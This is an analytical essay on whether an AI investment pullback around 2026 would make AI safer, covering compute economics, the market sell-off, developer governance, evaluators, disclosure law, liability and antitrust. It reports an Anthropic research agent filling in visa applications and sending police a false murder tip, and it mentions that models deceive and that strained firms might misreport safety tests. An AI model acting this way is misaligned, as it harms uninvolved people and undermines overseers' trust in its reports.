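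The parameter ρ describes how easily researchers can substitute for chips. If ρ is above zero, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments and getting more from each. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, as the research organization Epoch has pointed out.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that loses half its computing may be able to run only half as many of them, even though it keeps all its human researchers. This is a good reason to expect computing to matter more as AI takes over research, unless better software makes each system need much less of it.

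The timing of a pullback may matter more than any of these factors. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, and wrote that simply extending a compounding trend would imply superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is very aggressive, but if it were even roughly right, a pullback that took two years to reduce computing would come too late.

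Deliberately limiting research computing could slow AI progress sooner than an investment pullback would. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a developer's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, capabilities research otherwise uses 64%, so the limit would cut it by about three quarters. A pullback would be unlikely to remove that much computing so soon, because most of the chips would still be running.

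### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October 6 record. The 100 large companies in a related index lost $2.5 trillion of market value in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia fell 9%. The broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

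Elections two days earlier triggered the sell-off. Democrats won the midterms and voters overwhelmingly rejected data centers in local ballots, results that Oreskovic (2026) linked to the losses in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Investors also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, so the revenue shortfall contributed too.

A fall in Nvidia's share price makes its shareholders poorer, but it doesn't take cash from Nvidia or cancel orders for its chips. It affects investment only if it makes raising money harder or persuades managers that demand will be lower. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. This is a more direct warning than a fall in share prices, because lenders usually want higher interest on new loans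 when this insurance becomes more expensive.

Yet investors had not stopped funding AI, though they had become choosier about which companies to back. Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic completed its record share sale. On December 4 its shares were trading 45% above their offering price, Forlini reported. That day Nvidia's shares fell another 8% and CoreWeave's 12%, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive. OpenAI was still struggling to complete its funding round.

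### What the largest buyers plan to spend

Capital spending is a better sign of a pullback than share prices, and it was still rising fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald compared their forecasts for the full year:

| Forecast made in | Microsoft | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
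| January 2026 | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $115–135 billion | $175–185 billion | $200 billion | at least $640 billion |
| July 2026 | $175 billion | $130–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | $170 billion | $135–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft made the only cut between July and October, and attributed it to late deliveries of capacity from other firms. It had less to buy than it expected, which doesn't mean it was unwilling to pay.

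Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could together spend $1 trillion. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, compared with average growth of roughly 70% a year since 2024. Spending growth may therefore slow considerably even if the companies carry out their plans. They all gave these forecasts before the November sell-off, and their results in early 2027 will be the first good evidence of whether it changed their plans.

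OpenAI's computing plans also appeared to grow between February and July. OpenAI made the July plan before its revenue plateaued, so the plan is weak evidence of what the company will do next. But by December it had raised its cash burn forecast for 2026, which suggests it was not cutting back.

Data center delays could limit computing power even if investors keep funding construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that local opposition and new rules could pause construction, putting about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. If that capacity were delayed, AI developers would have less computing power than they planned, but existing data centers would become more valuable and their owners might find it easier to borrow.

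## Whether an investment pullback would make AI safer

A pullback would probably give safety researchers and lawmakers more time, but developers would come under financial strain well before they ran short of computing power. Whether AI became safer would depend on what developers cut, who took over the weak companies, and who used the extra time.

Amodei has argued for extra time, though he wants companies to gain it by agreeing to slow down. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too simple to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about preventing such behavior. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give legislators more time to pass laws and testers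 more time to develop better tests.

A pullback might also give developers less reason to rush. If investors stopped paying a large premium for the company they expect to lead, a developer would lose less by coming second.

But a delay helps only if safety work continues during it. Suppose developers would otherwise reach a dangerous capability in three years, and a slowdown adds a fourth:

| Scenario | Years available | Safety work per year | Total |
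|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Pullback, with safety work cut by 10% | 4 | 90 | 360 |
| Pullback, with safety work cut by 40% | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Chosen slowdown, with safety work raised by 20% | 4 | 120 | 480 |

The pullback does more harm than good if it cuts safety work by more than a quarter. If it delayed the capability by only three months, that threshold would be about 8%. Under the returns Gan assumes, a developer could cut its safety computing by three quarters before its learning slowed by a quarter, which makes the delay look worthwhile, but that model leaves out layoffs.

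### Who hopes for a crash

The December 2025 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues on economic grounds for a quick end to the boom. It quotes the labor economist Ron Hetrick, who thinks AI has deprived other industries of investment and that "very few people are benefiting from it". Some of the essay's evidence is now out of date. It cited flat adoption by large businesses and pilot projects that earned nothing, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown twelvefold. Hetrick's complaint about other industries doesn't depend on those figures.

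*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post written when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, argues that a crash could help make AI safer because executives short of money would struggle to resist new restrictions, and campaigners could join forces with artists, privacy advocates and others who already resent the industry. It argues that using a crash this way would be better than waiting for an AI disaster to change people's minds, since many people might die first.

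Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, expected that a crash might modestly delay powerful AI but would mainly harm the safety movement. Donors would lose money, people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. One reader replied that someone pessimistic enough about alignment might still prefer a crash, and could choose investments that would pay off if one happened.

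In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that AI progress would survive a crash because companies have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing. Leicht considers safety policy more vulnerable because its advocates earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than politicians expected, and opponents could present a crash as proof that those advocates were wrong. Leicht advises them to keep quiet until the mood changes, but sees a possible benefit if policymakers stop judging AI by its latest products, since some of the most serious risks come from models that developers use only internally.

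Much of this disagreement is about what would cause the crash. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* assumes that language models turn out to be a dead end, in which case dangerous AI is further away and researchers have more time. That assumption looked more plausible before 2026. A crash now could easily come from high interest rates or excessive construction while models kept improving. The public might then conclude that AI had been hype just as it was becoming more dangerous.

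### Strain before the slowdown

A pullback would take about two years to noticeably slow progress. During that time, developers would still have nearly all their chips, but their funding would be much less certain. Financial pressure could therefore make AI less safe before the pullback brought any safety benefit. Risk-shifting, such as releasing a model early as a gamble, would be most tempting in this period.

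Financially strained companies may mislead the people who rely on their reports. In an extreme example from the telecommunications crash after 2000, WorldCom, one of the largest American carriers, misstated its accounts by about $11 billion to hide its worsening finances, then went bankrupt in July 2002. Investors had relied on WorldCom's own figures, much as outsiders now rely on AI developers to report their own safety tests.

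Financial strain doesn't always last, though. Airlines' service got worse when they were in financial distress and recovered somewhat in bankruptcy. A crash that quickly forced a weak developer to restructure or sell itself might be safer than years of struggling to survive.

### Fewer and larger developers

Large companies would probably buy the developers that failed. In an essay summarized in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma expects a crash to leave a few survivors among some 70,000 AI start-ups. A reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* thought a company like Google could choose the researchers and nearly finished data center sites it wanted.

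The telecommunications industry also consolidated. In 2005 the regional carrier SBC bought AT&T for $16 billion, and Verizon agreed to buy MCI, WorldCom's successor, for about $8.5 billion.

Fewer developers could reduce the pressure to race. In the 2013 race model, cutting the number of bitterly opposed teams from five to two can lower the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. The remaining companies would also have more money for safety.

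But that model covers only the risk of a failed AI, not the danger that one or two companies might control an extremely powerful one that works. A pullback would leave safety researchers with fewer employers to choose from, so a threat to leave would carry less weight. A company that bought an AI developer might also abolish arrangements it found inconvenient, such as the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. A pullback would therefore reduce some of the danger from racing but concentrate power further. Which danger is worse depends on which companies survive and who can hold them to account.

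### What happened when AI funding collapsed before

AI research has lost its funding twice. In 1973, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill persuaded the British government to stop funding AI research except at a few universities. The US military's research agency, now called DARPA, also became disappointed with the field and in 1974 ended a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

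The second collapse began in 1987. Ordinary desktop computers had become good enough to replace specialized AI machines, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared. DARPA also deeply cut AI funding within its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. By one count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

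Research slowed, but many scientists continued it under names other than "AI". In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network design that later became standard for speech and translation. Businesses and video-game players also kept paying for faster chips. In 2012 a team used two gaming chips to train the neural network that won an image-recognition contest, a breakthrough for the field.

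A collapse now might slow research more, because the growth of computing for AI depends on investment in AI itself. A reader of Todd's newsletter similarly argued that the internet kept improving after the dot-com crash of 2000, but that AI has relied on rapid growth in investment and staff, which a crash would interrupt.

The earlier collapses offer little guidance on safety, because AI systems in 1974 and 1987 were too weak to be dangerous and there was almost no safety research to lose.

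### Cheap fiber and idle chips

US telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to competition. They expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By 2001 less than 5% of the long-distance fiber was in use, and over the next few years the price of capacity fell by roughly 90%. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

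The fiber was still there when demand caught up. If 5% is in use and traffic doubles every year, filling the rest takes a little over four years:

log₂(100% ÷ 5%) ≈ 4.3 years

YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, both benefiting from cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for.

Idle AI chips could similarly help whoever was still doing research. Suppose a developer's research budget fell by 40% but the rent for chips halved. It could then run:

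0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as many experiments

If a pullback made computing cheaper, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less than smaller buyers, because long contracts commit them to much of their computing. Smaller companies and universities could shop around. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* worried that researchers who no longer had to launch products would use cheap chips to invent more efficient designs. The 1990s offer some support for this, since people kept finding important methods with little money.

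Chips become outdated faster than fiber, however, so a jump based on idle chips would have to come soon after the crash. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom the Bulletin essay cites, doubts that newcomers with three-year-old chips could challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware. Buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips, so a revived industry could fill empty data centers with new chips far faster than it could build new data centers. The recovery might therefore undo some of the delay from a pullback.

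### Rescue by the state

The US government might not let a leading developer fail. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. But that sum would cover only ten weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026, and in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed.

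A financial rescue could help developers indirectly by making it easier to borrow for data centers. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies bubbles, expects the Federal Reserve to respond to a crash by putting huge amounts of cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. But Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has warned that record public debt could limit government spending to revive the economy.

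Governments have funded AI for strategic reasons before. The United States started the Strategic Computing program partly because Japan had announced an ambitious AI project. But DARPA cut the program's AI work when the results disappointed, so state money may not last either. After the telecommunications crash, the US government let WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt. It did care who bought what was left, and a Hong Kong company dropped its bid for Global Crossing in 2003 after a US security review.

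A state-funded developer would have less need to sell products and could be better protected against theft. But it might also work in secret, under officials who cared more about beating China than about testing. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

### Developers in China

Chinese companies might keep developing AI while American ones slowed down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because its policy favors using AI in factories, logistics and public services over building frontier models for their own sake.

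By October 2026 a Chinese model nearly matched what Anthropic's Mythos models could do in February at exploiting software flaws, a gap of about eight months in that skill. If American progress fell to 60% of its former pace and Chinese progress did not slow, the gap would close in:

8 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 20 months

That is probably too fast, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Investors in China could also lose confidence. But even a partial catch-up would leave American developers with a smaller lead, and so less time to be cautious. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a further problem because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Customers trying to save money in a recession would have good reason to switch to them.

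### Money for safety research

In a pullback, the largest loss of safety funding could come from developers, who pay for much safety research themselves. If OpenAI had devoted 1% of its 2025 research and development spending to safety, that would have been about $190 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, directed just over $60 million that year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

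Outside donors also depend on AI. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that charitable commitments tied to Anthropic's shares were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $136 billion at $83, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion. When the shares rose from about $79 to $107 in late November, the commitments gained about $46 billion in five days.

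These sums cover every kind of charity, and donors may give only a small part to AI safety. They also exclude the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, which Anthropic's prospectus calls "voluntary, revocable". Still, at $20 a share the commitments would be worth about $33 billion. A crash would have to wipe out nearly all of Anthropic's value before the commitments were worth less than safety groups receive now.

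The larger danger is timing, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 and can do little to protect their pledges from a crash before then. Safety groups that hire in expectation of the money could find themselves badly short of funds. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $160 million to grants, many of them for work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients never received all the money they had been promised.

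Some donors have made themselves less dependent on AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded the large funder Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). According to an overview on the grantmaking site Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it gives away any shares it receives by investing in AI companies, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million in 2025, across all causes, from donors other than its main one, though those donors may own AI shares too.

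A reader of Todd's post who wanted donors to sell their AI shares argued that owning them gives people a reason to oppose a pause in AI development. One possible benefit of a crash is that it would weaken that reason.

### A slowdown that someone chooses

In an investment pullback, developers cut whatever investors stop funding. Companies or governments that choose to slow down can limit the most dangerous research, move the freed chips and engineers to safety work, and continue the slowdown until they have met a safety standard. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for this kind of slowdown. A crash would spare the richest developers, however careless they were, and would end when investors returned, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems.

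It can be hard to tell from outside whether a developer is slowing down for safety or to save money. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry accused AI executives of using safety as cover for a real slowdown in growth. Axios also reported a view that slower development could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its computing costs. A developer may have both motives. Its use of its safety budget is better evidence of them than its announcement, because a developer that only wanted to save money would have little reason to move staff and chips to alignment.

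A deliberate slowdown may also be too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international deal. A market slowdown of a year or two would fall well short of that and would not bind anyone once investment returned.

An investment pullback would slow some companies that would never slow down voluntarily. It could also make it easier for developers to agree on a common limit. A developer struggling to pay for its computing might welcome such a limit, because it could then spend less without falling behind its rivals.

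## Rules that shield safety decisions from financial strain

A rule about delaying dangerous models helps only if it still binds a developer that is running out of money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards check this in advance by asking the finance chief to model a 90-day launch delay. Based on the earlier estimates of lost sales, the delay would cost OpenAI about $530 million and Anthropic up to $5.4 billion, and both could easily pay. But a developer that burned $45 billion a year and had $10 billion left would run out of cash after 81 days, so anyone who ordered the full delay would also be deciding whether the company survived.

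### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance three things, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026): shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors could use this duty to defend a costly delay, but they could also use it to defend an early release by arguing that Anthropic couldn't benefit humanity if it went bankrupt. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, but the public cannot.

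Two special shares carry most of the control at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees should have no financial interest in the company, holds a share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another, which elects the other three and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before completing its stock market listing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

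The founders would keep their majority even if Anthropic had to sell a lot of new stock in a crisis. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that their share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to force a release, but they can still sell their shares, which would make new funding more expensive and reduce the value of employees' pay.

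The trust has less direct power over releases than its control of the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a release to go ahead. They need the trust's approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. In other cases, the trust would have to work through the directors it elects, which might take too long to affect a launch.

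The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

Critics have also complained about secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque, and loops wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs it. Anthropic published the agreement with its October filing. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At Anthropic's share price in late November, that stake would probably cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement.

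The trust's powers are revocable too. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Both groups own shares, so they would lose money if the trust insisted on an expensive pause. Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth about $25.5 billion at the November 30 closing price of $106.45. After giving away the 80% they have promised, each would keep about $5 billion.

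### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general also requires the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety matters.

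On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's, because the committee can veto a release directly and the directors cannot weigh safety against profit. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has money at stake. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. If a delay lowered that valuation by 5%, the foundation would have about $16 billion less to spend on its charitable work.

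Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this made it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote.

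Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee appears to have publicly blocked a release that management wanted. The closest precedent is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so it did not test a safety veto. But the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. A board that stopped a launch during a cash crisis could face the same opposition from staff and investors.

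Investors can also demand changes to the structure itself, as SoftBank did with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI had other ways to raise money, but a company with a few weeks of cash left would find such demands much harder to refuse.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

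OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In 2026 OpenAI often released new models seven to ten weeks apart, so a two-month delay could mean that the next model was out before the public could read a report's warnings.

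These evaluators cannot stop a launch, but they make it harder to hide a bad result. A struggling developer would save almost nothing by ending their access, but it would have a much stronger reason to do so if the evaluators were about to publish something that could frighten investors. METR depends on the company's agreement, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank for shutting them out.

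### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary practices into legal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

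A developer short of money could absorb the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. At an annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in under 11 minutes, and by the earlier estimate, a week's delay costs it $41 million. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For OpenAI in 2026, that would be about $1 billion, roughly the cost of 25 weeks of delay.

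SB 53 also lets a developer loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. Its rules for individual models may also miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which used fewer computing operations than the law's threshold of 10²⁶.

Some incidents probably fall outside the law too. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic said the agent was not a frontier model. The company told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its records. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all such incidents immediately.

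### Amodei's outline for federal law

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and government power to block training that is too risky. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day wait.

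A wait required by law would cost each company less than a voluntary one because its American rivals would also have to wait, so investors could not punish it for falling behind them. Chinese developers would be free to continue, but Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect that lead by restricting chip exports.

He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that had followed every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough because developers' incentives "do not line up" with safety.

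David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could benefit, since it already does much of what the law would require and smaller rivals might struggle with the cost. That is a good reason to examine the details, but the rules would also limit Anthropic when it was short of money.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

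Amodei would make developers pay for harm only when they fail to take reasonable care. Strict liability would make them pay however careful they had been, as tiger owners must in many places. Kahn reports that strict liability gained support in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. It would spare courts from having to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. But it could discourage developers from releasing open models, whose use they cannot control. It might also push developers to compete with their own customers, presumably because they would rather run a business themselves than pay for their customers' mistakes.

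Its main weakness is the judgment-proof problem (a company cannot pay out more than it has), which a cash crisis makes worse.

Compulsory insurance could help. In the earlier example, a developer with $250 billion in assets could cause a $1 trillion accident. Suppose the law makes it insure the other $750 billion:

| Spending on care | Chance of the accident | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 2% | $15 billion |
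| $9 billion | 1% | $7.5 billion |

The developer would spend the extra $5 billion on care because its premium would fall by $7.5 billion. This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. If the insurer charged everyone the same, insurance would give the developer no extra reason to take care.

Nobody sells that much cover. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure.

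Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages in smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing the $1 trillion accident and a 10% chance of causing a related $1 billion one. A 1% chance of the $750 billion it could never pay is an average loss of $7.5 billion. To cover that loss with a 10% chance of being imposed, the extra penalty for the smaller accident would have to be $75 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and this would be 75 times. Congress would probably have to change the law.

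### The antitrust obstacle

Developers could try to protect each other from commercial pressure by agreeing to slow down. US antitrust law makes this risky, because an agreement between competitors to delay products can look like a cartel, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

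In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

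An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be harder to defend if they were under financial strain. If they agreed to buy less computing just as investors were pulling out, a court could reasonably suspect that they were trying to save money or keep prices up. They can still slow down separately or lobby together for a law that slows everyone.

### Parallels with aviation and nuclear power

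The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every US nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. METR's employees at Anthropic have a similar job, but without a regulator behind them. The other AI arrangements also have partial counterparts:

| Arrangement for AI | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
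| OpenAI's safety committee | Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA | Committee members are not employees, but no regulator supervises their decisions |
| SB 53's incident reports | Airlines' accident reports | No independent agency investigates every serious case and publishes its findings |
| Amodei's proposed power to block training | Aircraft certificates and reactor licenses | Congress has not passed it |
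| Compulsory insurance | Insurance for nuclear accidents | Nuclear operators must already have it |

US law requires each nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each owner has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. The law caps liability at roughly that amount, far less than the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which was well over $100 billion.

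In a cash crisis, a regulator's power to withhold permission to sell a model has an advantage over fines and damages, because it does not depend on how much money the company has left. A developer close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it will never pay, but it still cannot legally sell the model without permission. The regulator would have to be willing to use that power even if a delay might bankrupt a company whose models hospitals and banks relied on.
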